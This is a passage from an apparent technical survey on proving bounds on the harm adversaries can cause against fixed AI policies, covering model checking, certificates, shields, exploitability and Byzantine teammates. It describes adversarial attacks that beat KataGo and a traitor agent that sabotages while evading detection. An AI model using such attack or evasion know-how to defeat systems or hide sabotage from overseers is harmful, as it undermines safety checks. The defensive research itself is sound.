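With one decision left, the cart cannot both reach a and push there. With k ≥ 2 decisions left, the best value is 0.2 − 0.14 × 0.9^(k−2), which is about 0.14 for ten decisions and 0.193 for thirty. The value rises towards 0.2 because a cart that keeps waiting eventually reaches a, without risking a safe end on the way. Testers who tried only immediate pushes would measure 6%, less than a third of what a patient adversary can achieve with thirty decisions.

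Under a deadline, the cart does best to wait in n until two decisions remain and then push, so it has to track how many decisions are left. Without a deadline, it never pushes in n and needs no memory. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues describe the same pattern more generally in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), where the strategies they compute are memoryless for unlimited horizons but depend on the time step for limited ones.

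### From a computed value to a proven bound

Value iteration starts at 0 and approaches the true probability from below, so a program that stops early understates the harm. PRISM-games, a model checker from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, stops when the values change by less than a chosen relative amount. With a threshold of 1%, it would stop in this example at about 0.185 instead of 0.2. Thresholds are usually much smaller, but the error can still be large if the values rise slowly. The calculation is exact apart from rounding when it covers a fixed number of steps.

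A certificate avoids the problem. It assigns each state s a nonnegative number c(s), which equals 1 in harmful states. A reviewer checks that, in every other state, no adversary action makes the expected value of c at the next state higher than c(s). If so, c cannot rise on average before play reaches a harmful state, and the probability of reaching one from s is at most c(s).

In the example, c is 0.2 at both n and a, and 0 at the safe end. Pushing in n gives an average of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, waiting gives 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.2, and pushing in a gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. None of these exceeds 0.2, which proves the bound for a patient adversary. The check takes one pass through the states, and the reviewer doesn't have to trust the program that found the values of c.

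### Simultaneous moves and hidden information

Vehicles at a crossing often choose at the same moment. In such concurrent games, the best strategy may be to choose at random, and PRISM-games has to solve a linear program for every state at every step. If a robot and a cart collide whenever they pick the same side, a robot that picks by tossing a coin collides half the time, whatever the cart does. A turn-based model would give a collision probability of 1 if the cart saw the robot's choice first, and 0 if the robot saw the cart's.

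Fixing the robot's policy removes the need for the linear programs. The check averages over the robot's coin toss and then picks the cart's best action. In the model, the cart must see the result of the toss only if it could see it in reality.

PRISM-games can also compute equilibria, but these assume that each side pursues its own stated goal. In a study of two aircraft with collision-avoidance systems, the aircraft reached a safe separation sooner under equilibrium strategies than under strategies from an analysis that treated them as opponents. This result would not hold if one pilot wanted a collision.

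Some logics consider only a limited class of strategies. In *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), an agent's choices depend only on its own local state. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) uses a logic called NatATL, which allows only strategies that agents with limited memory and computing power could carry out. A language model proposes such strategies and a model checker verifies them. This is useful for finding attacks, but a proof that no simple strategy forces harm does not rule out a complicated one that does.

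When computing a harm bound, it is safer to assume the adversary sees everything, because hiding information from it can only reduce the harm it causes. This assumption also makes the calculation easier. If the adversary sees only part of the state and has unlimited time, no algorithm can decide in every case whether its highest probability of causing harm exceeds a given threshold, even with finitely many states.

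### How large the game can be

Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared two ways of storing a turn-based game in PRISM-games. The explicit method lists every transition. The symbolic method uses decision diagrams, which store repeated parts of the model only once. The table shows four of their test cases. Both sides were free to choose their moves, and the tests ran with 16 GB of memory.

| Model | States | Build, explicit | Build, symbolic | Check, explicit | Check, symbolic |
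|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder and observer on a grid | 1,436,404 | 19 s | 1 s | 1,558 s | 161 s |
| Task scheduling with faulty processors | 1,759,348 | 25 s | 2 s | 171 s | 829 s |
| Human–robot navigation | 8,732,493 | 10,010 s | 3 s | 323 s | 62 s |
| Human–robot navigation, larger version | 17,052,941 | Out of memory | 5 s | Out of memory | 169 s |

The symbolic method always built the model faster, but its value iteration was often slower. The method also depends on regular structure, which a neural network's choices may lack.

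Fixing the policy also makes the problem easier in theory. A linear program can find the highest probability the adversary can achieve in time polynomial in the number of states, whereas nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based stochastic games where neither player's policy is fixed. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, ten vehicles on a grid of 400 cells have about 10²⁶ joint positions.

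Richer formulas also take longer to check. *ATL*AS* (2025) presents a model checker for ATL*, a logic that can combine many temporal conditions on what a coalition can achieve. In the worst case, its running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Checking finite runs was considerably faster than checking infinite ones, so a deadline in the formula shortens checking in practice and makes the bound more meaningful. The paper also applies the tool to a cybersecurity scenario with an attacker and a defender.

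### Model checking a trained network

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects reinforcement learning to the model checker Storm. As Storm builds the model, it runs the neural network on each state and follows only the action the network outputs, so it never builds states that the policy cannot reach.

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends this to several agents. A variable in the state records whose turn it is, and the program queries that agent's network. One test used the end of a simplified Pokémon battle, in which both sides have 20 hit points and one healing item is left. The model had 6,720 states, and the check took 401 seconds. Without the networks, the model of the game had 31.5 million states, and the computer ran out of memory. The new method did not finish checking a full battle within 24 hours.

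In another test, three agents collected coins on a small grid. The check took 47 seconds and gave a 36% probability of a collision. That figure holds only if all three agents play their learned policies, because the method fixes every agent's policy. To bound the harm an adversary could cause, the program would query the network only where the protected policy moves and follow every possible action where the adversary moves. In the Pokémon example, the number of states would then be between 6,720 and 31.5 million.

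The method also replaces a randomized policy with its most likely action in each state, which can understate the probability of harm. Suppose the robot in state a swerves with probability 0.51 and brakes with probability 0.49. The check would treat it as always swerving and report a collision probability of 0.05. Braking leads to a collision with probability 0.2, so the true value is 0.51 × 0.05 + 0.49 × 0.2, or about 0.12.

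### Neural perception and continuous states

Real vehicles have positions and speeds that vary continuously, so a program cannot query the network in every state. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) propose a model for this case in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*. Each agent has finitely many internal states and actions. A neural network maps the state of the continuous environment to one of finitely many observations, called percepts, and the agent's available actions can depend on the percept. The model can also represent a fixed learned policy if the percept is the action the network recommends and only that action is available.

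The algorithm divides the environment into regions and stores one value for each. Suppose a network outputs "near" when the cart is less than 1.5 metres away, and the cart approaches by 1 metre per step. After the first update, the value may change at 1.5 metres, and the second and third updates may add changes at 2.5 and 3.5 metres. With several dimensions and actions, these boundaries can divide the environment into very many regions.

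Yan and colleagues prove that their value iteration converges for two opposed agents, assuming that the model's components are constant within each of finitely many regions, both agents see the full state, and later rewards are discounted. Because of this discounting, the result is a bound on discounted harm, which has to be converted into a probability over a stated number of steps.

Without discounting or a deadline, the problem can be unsolvable. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether play in such a game can ever reach a given set of states, even if the game has no randomness. The paper therefore limits the number of steps. For games without randomness, earlier work had expressed the step-limited question as a mixed-integer program, the same kind of problem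 used to check auction networks.

Just finding the regions takes a lot of computation. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares methods for finding all the inputs that lead a network to an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one took 12.8 seconds and found 90.8% of the unsafe region. The approximate method is useful for debugging, but an adversary could steer the system into the remaining 9.2%.

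### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

A designer can replace the network with a model that is easier to check. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did this for drones that exchange learned messages. Three to seven drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets, and each message is one of 128 codes.

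They recorded 100,000 decisions of the neural policies and trained a decision tree for each drone to imitate them. A tree chooses an action through a series of tests, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of new cases. Agreement fell to 78.2% when the trees used raw observations instead of hand-designed features. A translator then turned the trees into a model for PRISM, the model checker that PRISM-games extends.

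To limit the number of states, the method checks two drones at a time and replaces the others with a statistical model of their usual behaviour. It then adds up the collision probabilities of all the pairs, which gives a valid upper bound if each pair's probability is correct. The whole procedure took 18 minutes for three drones (142,000 states), 52 minutes for five (1.28 million) and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven (9.87 million). With five drones, the collision probability was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%, and 16 of 18 required properties held.

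The distilled model is not the network, however. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the network's probability of harm is at most

p̂ + H · ε

where p̂ is the tree's probability, H is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the bound is about 4.2, which is useless for a probability. To guarantee 1%, the tree could disagree with the network at most about once in 28,600 decisions. If the errors of five drones add up, the limit is about once in 143,000.

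Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound is vacuous and rely on simulation instead. In 10,000 simulated episodes, the neural policies collided in 0.2% and the trees in 0.3%. The difference was larger for capturing all the targets, which the neural policies did in 48.2% of episodes and the trees in 43.8%.

The error in the statistical model can also exceed the 1% limit for seven drones. The paper allows an error of 0.08 percentage points for each pair and concludes that the total stays well below 1%, but seven drones form 21 pairs, so the errors can add up to 1.68 points. The paper proposes replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges, and predicts that this would raise the bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

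These figures don't account for an adversary. All the drones cooperate and start at random positions, and the 97.9% agreement is an average over the situations they encountered. An opponent could seek out situations where the tree and the network disagree. Crowded areas, which a hostile drone could help create, accounted for 68% of the disagreements. The model also treats part of the uncertainty about the drones' actions as random noise, but a network makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input.

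The trees themselves could be deployed instead of the networks, which would make the transfer bound unnecessary. One drone could then be treated as the adversary, free to take any of its actions. The statistical models of the other drones would have to be removed, because they describe how drones behave when they cooperate, and a hostile drone could change that behaviour.

### Shields

While the policy runs, a shield overrides any action that would let the adversary force harm. To build the shield, a program starts with the set of all harmless states. It removes every state in which every action available to the policy could lead outside the set, depending on the adversary's move or chance. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The shield permits only actions that keep play within the remaining set.

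Suppose the robot approaches a crossing that the cart may be blocking. At each step, the robot can keep its speed or change it by 1, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. Braking from speed 3 takes 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells, so when the robot is at that speed four cells from the crossing, the shield allows it only to brake. From three cells away, it can no longer stop before the crossing. A filter that checked only one step ahead would not detect this, because the robot could brake to speed 2 and end that step one cell short of the crossing, but it would still be moving too fast to avoid entering on the next step.

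The guarantee extends to agents outside the designer's control if the model allows every action they can physically take. A shield for a team may let one robot go because the other robot's shield will make that other robot wait. If the other robot belongs to another firm, the designer can't count on it to wait, so the first robot's shield must let the first robot go only where no move by the other can cause a collision. The system must also start in a safe state, observe the state correctly and act in time.

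A shield does not guarantee that the robot reaches its destination. If the cart never leaves the crossing, the robot waits forever, which is harmless only if the designer does not count delay as harm.

Sometimes no action is completely safe. In state a, a shield could make the robot swerve, but this would only cut the patient adversary's probability of causing harm from 0.2 to 0.05. A shield can permit actions with a small risk, but the limit has to apply to the whole run because these risks accumulate. If the shield allows a 0.1% chance of collision at every step, an adversary that keeps the robot at risk for 1,000 steps can cause a collision with a probability of about 63%.

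According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with discrete states. For continuous systems, engineers use control barrier functions, which assign each state a safety margin that the controller must keep at or above zero. If a neural network learns this function from data, someone still has to verify that network.

### Why multi-agent policies remain an open challenge

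Marzari and colleagues name multi-agent policies and policies with memory as the two settings that most clearly expose the limits of current verification. The two often occur together, because agents that see only part of the environment may need memory to coordinate. Checking a policy with memory means covering every memory state that could arise in play. Existing approximations usually also include impossible states, which can cause false alarms or make the bounds too loose.

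Safety also depends on combinations of actions. At a crossing, either of two vehicles can go safely if the other waits. A rule about one vehicle's action alone would either forbid it to go or miss the case where both go. For cooperative teams, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as at least one agent's own network breaking the required property, and they ask when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

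Their definition does not cover opponents. They say strategic opponents would fundamentally change both what counts as a violation and how hard it is to check for one. When one policy is fixed and the model is finite, the adversary's decision problem defines what counts as a violation, but the number of states still limits what can be checked. The running times of different tools are also hard to compare because verification over many steps has no standard benchmarks.

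## Measuring how far a fixed policy can be exploited

Exact model checking has to cover every state an adversary can reach, which is impossible in a game like Go, with about 10¹⁷² states. In such games, one can still look for bounds on the most an adversary can gain. An attacker trained against the policy gives a lower bound, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

### A lower and an upper limit

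In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. If both play optimally, the opponent gets a fixed expected payoff v, the value of the game to the opponent. The exploitability of a policy π is the amount by which a best response exceeds it:

expl(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

where u(σ, π) is the opponent's expected payoff from strategy σ. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors for one point per round and picks rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. The value is 0. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a fifth of them, for an average gain of 0.30. Always playing rock or scissors loses points, so the exploitability is 0.30.

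If the opponent's payoff is the probability of harm, the harm bound is v + expl(π). The warehouse robot that always brakes in state a has a collision probability of 0.2 there. Swerving would limit that probability to 0.05, so the robot's exploitability in state a is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15.

Any attacker's expected gain is a lower limit on the policy's exploitability, because the best response does at least as well. In rock-paper-scissors, an attacker who mixes paper and rock equally gains only 0.10, a third of the exploitability. If, in a larger game, the best attacker found gains 0.30 and a certificate proves that nobody can gain more than 0.45, the exploitability lies between 0.30 and 0.45. A designer can then deploy the policy if the most they can tolerate is 0.5, but must reject it if their limit is 0.25. If their limit is 0.4, they need a stronger attacker or a tighter certificate to decide.

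Trained attackers can fall well short of the best response. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended policies against 432 attackers, all trained with the same method but different settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one policy had little overlap with the strongest 5% against another, so an attacker tuned on one policy may miss a serious weakness in the next. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes ISMCTS-BR, which uses tree search to learn a best response, and MADRID, which, without training an attacker, looks for situations that a policy handles badly. These methods also give only lower bounds on how far a policy can be exploited.

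### Certificates from partial exploration

Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, prove upper limits on how far a policy can be exploited after exploring only part of a game. Their program stores the explored part of the game tree, called a trunk, and records the lowest and highest payoffs that could follow each point where the trunk stops. It then computes the opponent's best response as if every unexplored branch gave the opponent its highest possible payoff.

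Suppose a game has value 0, and the opponent of a fixed policy can start with move A or move B. Move A is worth 0.30. Move B leads half the time to a payoff of 0.10 and half the time to an unexplored branch with a payoff between 0 and 0.80.

| Opponent's move | Unexplored branch pays the least | Unexplored branch pays the most |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Better of the two | 0.30 | 0.45 |

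The exploitability is therefore between 0.30 and 0.45. If further exploration shows that the branch yields at most 0.40, then B is worth at most 0.25 and the exploitability is exactly 0.30.

The value of the game is usually unknown, so the certificate also includes a strategy x for the opponent. Let α(x) be the payoff that x guarantees if every unexplored branch pays the opponent the least, and β(π) the most that any opponent can get against π if every such branch pays the most. The value is at least α(x), and so

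expl(π) ≤ β(π) − α(x)

A reviewer can check this in time proportional to the size of the trunk. The limit holds whatever the policy does at decision points outside the trunk, because β(π) already assumes the worst case there. But the payoff limits must be correct. If the unexplored branch could have a payoff of 5 instead of at most 0.80, the limit of 0.45 would be false.

To find a certificate, the program solves the trunk twice, once with the lowest payoffs for the unexplored branches and once with the highest. It explores the branches that would be reached if both players were optimistic about them, then solves the larger trunk. Once the two values differ by at most ε, it outputs a cautious strategy for each player, and the exploitabilities of these strategies add up to at most ε.

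This procedure both chooses the policy and certifies it. The inequality also holds for a policy that somebody else has trained, but the trunk may need to be much larger. An equilibrium strategy may use only a few actions, while a neural network often gives every action some probability and so reaches far more of the game. Zhang and Sandholm leave open how to find the smallest trunk for given strategies.

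### Which games have short certificates

Zhang and Sandholm tested the method on Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid numbered cards for prizes, and Leduc, a small form of poker with one private card per player and one shared card. The certificates were exact, so the proven exploitability was zero to within the solver's numerical tolerance.

| Game | Nodes in the game tree | Explored | Needed for the certificate |
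|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, second player sees each bid | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, hidden bids, random prize order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 197,736 | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

This version of Leduc allows unlimited raises, so its full game tree is infinite. The node counts above include at most 12 raises in a row, and the program never had to explore beyond that point.

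The first row has the smallest certificate because neither player has hidden information. In such a game, a certificate needs only about √N nodes, where N is the number of possible endings, if there are also no chance events, the players alternate, and every position offers the same number of moves. It can be this small because one good reply to a bad move is enough to rule that move out. A game of this kind with 10¹² endings needs about a million nodes. For Go, a square-root saving would still leave at least 10⁸⁶ nodes.

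Games in which each player makes a single hidden choice have approximate certificates of order √N · log N / ε², because they always have a near-equilibrium in which each player randomizes over only a few actions. An exact certificate may have to include the whole game.

Games with hidden information and several moves can lack short certificates, even approximate ones. In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose they play many rounds, and only the second player learns what the other chose. Zhang and Sandholm prove that an ε-certificate for this game needs at least about N^(1−cε) nodes, where N is the number of nodes in the full game tree and c is some constant. For small ε, this is nearly the whole tree, which has about 1.1 trillion endings after 20 rounds.

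Short certificates can also be hard to find when they exist. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better than logarithmic approximation to the size of the smallest certificate, even with the whole tree available. This matters little in practice, since any certificate of manageable size is enough. A more serious problem is that with only a simulator, the worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the smallest certificate, because a program without hints about where to look may explore the decisive branch last.

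### When the simulator only plays whole games

The 2020 method needs a simulator that can jump to any position, and its experiments assume known chance probabilities. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, drop both requirements. Their program plays whole games from the start, adds the positions it visits to the trunk, and estimates chance probabilities from the observed frequencies. To allow for sampling error, it widens the payoff limits at each chance event by

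√[ (m ln 2 + ln(t²Cn)) / (2k) ]

times the range of payoffs that could follow. Here m is the number of outcomes of the event, k is how often the program has observed it, t is the number of games played, C is the number of chance events in the trunk, and n is the number of players. After 10,000 two-player games, with ten chance events in the trunk and 1,000 observations of an event with two outcomes, the margin is about 11% of the range.

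The result is a high-probability certificate: after t games, the limits are wrong with probability at most 2/t², or two in a hundred million for t = 10,000. The gap between the limits shrinks in proportion to √(log t / t), so halving it takes a little more than four times as many games. Zhang and Sandholm prove that no method can achieve a better rate in general.

The program was tested on four-card Goofspiel, which has 54,421 nodes, and 13-rank Leduc, which has 166,366 nodes under this version's rules. Without exploration, the payoff ranges alone limit the gap to 20 points in Goofspiel and 26 in Leduc. The program proved lower limits after fewer games than the game tree has nodes. This is a low standard, since a limit of 19 points would also meet it but be of no use to a designer.

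### Agents that certify their own deviations

An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability, but it may win little from a weak opponent. An agent that departs from equilibrium to exploit the opponent's mistakes becomes exploitable itself. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (July 2026), Li and Huang let an agent do this within a fixed budget.

1. The agent records how often the opponent takes each action and looks for frequencies that differ from equilibrium by more than chance would explain.
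2. It builds a cautious model of the opponent and computes a counter-strategy. The calculation assumes that the opponent follows the model only part of the time and otherwise plays freely.
3. It computes the best response to the complete counter-strategy over the whole game tree, which gives the exploitability.
4. It plays the counter-strategy only if this figure is within the budget.

A mistaken model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but cannot push its expected loss above the budget, even against opponents who know the agent's strategy and adapt to it. The budget applies per hand, so an agent with a budget of 0.15 chips could lose up to 120 chips on average over 800 hands.

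Against 24 flawed opponents in Leduc poker, the agent won 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play, and no strategy it used had an exploitability above 0.15. Another agent used the same opponent model but played a best response to that model half the time. It won 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04, because a best response to a slightly wrong model can involve extreme choices that are easy to punish.

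Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands played against opponents that adapted to the agent, in two versions of Leduc and a dice game. Expected losses never exceeded the certificates by more than the solver's tolerance. Given the proof, the audit mainly tests whether the code is correct. With the budget removed, one of these opponents won 1.79 chips per hand in Leduc.

The certificate took about 3 milliseconds to compute in Leduc, compared with 6.6 seconds for the counter-strategy. But Leduc has only 288 distinct decision situations, and the method needs a best response over the whole game tree. In a larger game, one could try computing a certificate from partial exploration instead. If it overstated the exploitability by 0.10, only 0.05 of the 0.15 budget would remain for useful deviations.

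### How attackers beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against fixed versions of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. The attackers first played older versions with little search, then stronger ones as they improved. When looking ahead, they used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

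The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level they estimate to be well above the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million visits. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo fails to detect the threat in time.

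The attacker loses to amateur Go players. It beats the fixed policy by exploiting one weakness, which is why the policy's strong results against ordinary opponents did not reveal that weakness. If the players draw lots for colours, the game is symmetric and each side has a 50% chance of winning under optimal play. The attacker's 97% win rate then means the policy's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. The version with ten million visits is a different policy, and the lower bound on its exploitability is 0.22.

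Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, added hand-written examples of the ring attack to its training. The second trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The third replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

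| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written examples, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

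In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training this attacker took 6% as much compute as training the network it beat.

Both kinds of adversarial training protected against the attacks used in training. The original ring attacker, for instance, never beat the networks trained on hand-written examples. But each defence failed once somebody trained a new attacker against it, so a defender's record against old attackers is weak evidence of how exploitable it is. The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But that 4% is also only a lower limit on how often an attacker could win, and the last-round attacker won far more often against the same defender.

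### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

Later designs have reduced the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that the original ring attacker succeeds significantly less often against it. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

KataGo's training project released stronger networks in March and April 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in *Transformers are here* that KataGo had also released transformer-based networks by August. The project's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they do not measure how a network would do against an attacker trained to beat it. There appears to be no published test of the 2026 networks against newly trained attackers, so their exploitability is unknown. The switch to transformers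 is not enough reason to assume they are safe, because the vision transformer lost 78% of its games, though Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper one would resist the attack.

They suggest that other training methods might work better than self-play, such as training against a population of strategies or aiming directly for an equilibrium. Even if every known attacker failed against a program trained this way, that would give only a lower limit on how far it can be exploited.

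### More than two players, or other payoffs

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the opponent the same payoff v. A policy with exploitability ε therefore holds every opponent to at most v + ε, whatever that opponent wants. This guarantee fails when the players' interests are not directly opposed. In the earlier example, two vehicles can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. A robot that keeps left will collide with a cart that keeps right, even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy.

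Outside zero-sum games, finding an equilibrium is believed to be intractable even with two players, but checking one is easy. Zhang and Sandholm's certificates work for any number of players and any payoffs, if the reviewer compares each player's best case from deviating with its worst case from complying. Their 2021 method can also find certificates in these games, though only for the weaker coarse correlated equilibria. Like other equilibrium guarantees, these certificates limit how much a player can gain by deviating alone, but not the harm to others.

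Players can gain by colluding even when none can gain alone, as a three-player game shows. Each player picks heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If everybody tosses a fair coin, each expects 0 and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so an exact certificate exists. If two players agree to always pick heads while the third still tosses a coin, the third differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average. If the two colluders instead toss a coin in secret each round and both pick the result, no strategy can reduce the third player's average loss.

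A designer can treat all the other players as a single opponent whose payoff is the harm they cause. The game then has two sides with opposed interests, so the upper limits apply again. In the coin game, the third player's guaranteed payoff is −1 instead of 0. If the real players have separate private information, the designer can assume they share it. The bound remains valid but may be much higher than the harm they could actually cause.

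Results from trained attackers are also harder to interpret when the players depend on each other. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested policies in a game where two agents earn rewards by collecting coins. An attacker trained only to lower its partner's reward refused to collect coins, and every policy scored zero against it, so the scores did not show which policies were robust. The paper therefore restricts attackers to rational play, which did reveal differences between the policies. This test suits partners who want to do well themselves, but it can miss the worst case if an adversary is willing to sacrifice its own reward, so a bound on harm has to include sabotage.

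## Compromised teammates, messages and observations

A designer who treats all the other players as a single opponent gets a valid bound on harm, but it may be far too pessimistic for a team. An attacker who breaks into one or two of ten robots still faces eight or nine that follow their policies. Better guarantees are possible if the designer can assume a limit on how many members, messages or sensors the adversary controls.

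### Resilience and immunity

In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern call a set of strategies, one for each player, k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can benefit any of its members by deviating together. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient. Honest reporting under VCG payments is not always 2-resilient, since two agents can cancel each other's payments.

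The strategies are t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anybody outside the group worse off. For every such group T, every joint strategy τ_T it could use, and every player i outside it,

uᵢ(τ_T, σ₋T) ≥ uᵢ(σ)

Suppose five firms each send a robot to lift a heavy load. If all five take part, each firm gets 2. If any robot drives off, its firm gets 1 from other work, and the firms whose robots stay get 0. No coalition can gain by leaving, so taking part is k-resilient for every k. But a single robot that drives off, through malice or a fault, cuts the payoff of every remaining firm from 2 to 0, so taking part is not even 1-immune.

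Resilience protects the team only from members who want to gain something. Immunity concerns harm, and its definition ignores the deviators' payoffs, so it covers both saboteurs and broken machines. If each player's payoff is minus the expected harm, t-immunity is an influence bound of zero against any t members. Few physical teams can achieve this, but relaxing the definition to allow a loss of up to Δ gives an influence bound of Δ. Like any influence bound, immunity does not rule out harm that the team causes without a traitor. Harm to bystanders counts only if the payoffs include it.

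Abraham and colleagues combine the two properties by requiring that k colluding players cannot gain even while t others behave arbitrarily. They show that if there are more than 3k + 3t players, the players can replace a trusted mediator with private messages to each other and keep this property. With two colluders and one arbitrary player, the group must therefore have at least ten players.

### A traitor of unknown identity

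*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a team in which one member may be a traitor. Each member is assigned a hidden type, loyal or traitor, at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. The traitor can take any action. The loyal members know only their own observations, and their policies, which no longer change, must withstand the worst possible traitor.

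Earlier methods chose a policy that does well on average over the possible traitors. In the new method, each agent updates the probability that a teammate is the traitor and acts on the latest value. Suppose a robot initially gives a teammate a 10% chance of being the traitor, and that a loyal robot blocks the aisle in 5% of encounters and a traitor in 50%. After one block, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%. After two blocks in a row, it is about 92%, and the robot can stop relying on that teammate.

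An equilibrium of this kind exists if there are finitely many agents, states, observations and actions, and the policies are stationary. The loyal agents may have to randomise, because a predictable team can be easier to sabotage. Li and colleagues also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the updating policy does at least as well against the worst traitor as one that averages over the initial probabilities.

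The proof assumes that the agents' probabilities converge to the truth, but a traitor that blocks the aisle in exactly 5% of encounters leaves the probability at 10%, and can save its sabotage for one critical moment. The result also sets no limit on the harm done before the agents identify the traitor.

The theorem also does not fully apply to the trained policies. Bayes' rule requires knowing the other agents' policies, which are not available after deployment, so a neural network estimates the probabilities instead. The training algorithm updates the traitor's policy faster than the loyal agents' policies and converges with probability 1 under certain conditions, but nobody has proved how close it gets after finite training. The evidence for the trained policies therefore comes from tests with attackers trained against them, and these tests can miss the worst case. Averaged over several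 kinds of attack, the method earned about 25% more reward than the baselines in a StarCraft battle and about 6% more in two simpler games.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, August 2026) cites an extension of this approach to agents with different goals and to a fixed number of corrupted members. Sun and Wang themselves drop the initial probabilities and study what a team can learn while corrupted members are active.

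### Learning while a traitor hides

In the model of Sun and Wang, a central planner announces an action for every member. A fixed group of compromised members sees the plan and may replace its own actions before the team acts. The planner sees the plan, the reward and the next state, but not who is compromised or what they did.

Whether randomising helps the planner depends on whether the traitors see the plan. In the example of the robot and the cart that collide when they pick the same side, tossing a coin reduces the risk only if the adversary cannot see the result first. Sun and Wang prove that the planner does not need to randomise against traitors who see the plan. They also prove that, in this case, the worst traitors against a policy based on the current state need to know only the current step, state and plan.

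An auditor with a finite model of the environment can therefore calculate the worst case with the same recursion as any other harm bound, treating the compromised members' actions as the adversary's moves. If any two of ten robots may be compromised, the auditor runs the recursion for each of the 45 pairs and takes the highest result as the harm bound.

Without such a model, the planner may never learn which policies are safe. Suppose robot 1 can use the north or the south aisle, and robot 2, which is compromised, can block only one of them. If robot 2 blocks neither aisle for 1,000 deliveries, every delivery succeeds and the records look the same whichever aisle it can block. In at least one of the two cases, the planner will therefore send robot 1 down the aisle robot 2 can block at least 500 times on average.

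Sun and Wang prove this with an equivalent example. They measure how far a policy's worst-case return falls below the best worst-case return any policy could achieve. No algorithm can keep the total shortfall over K episodes below K/2 in both cases, even if it is given the traitor's identity.

They also give an algorithm whose total expected shortfall is at most

114 · H² · S · √(A · K · Λ) + D

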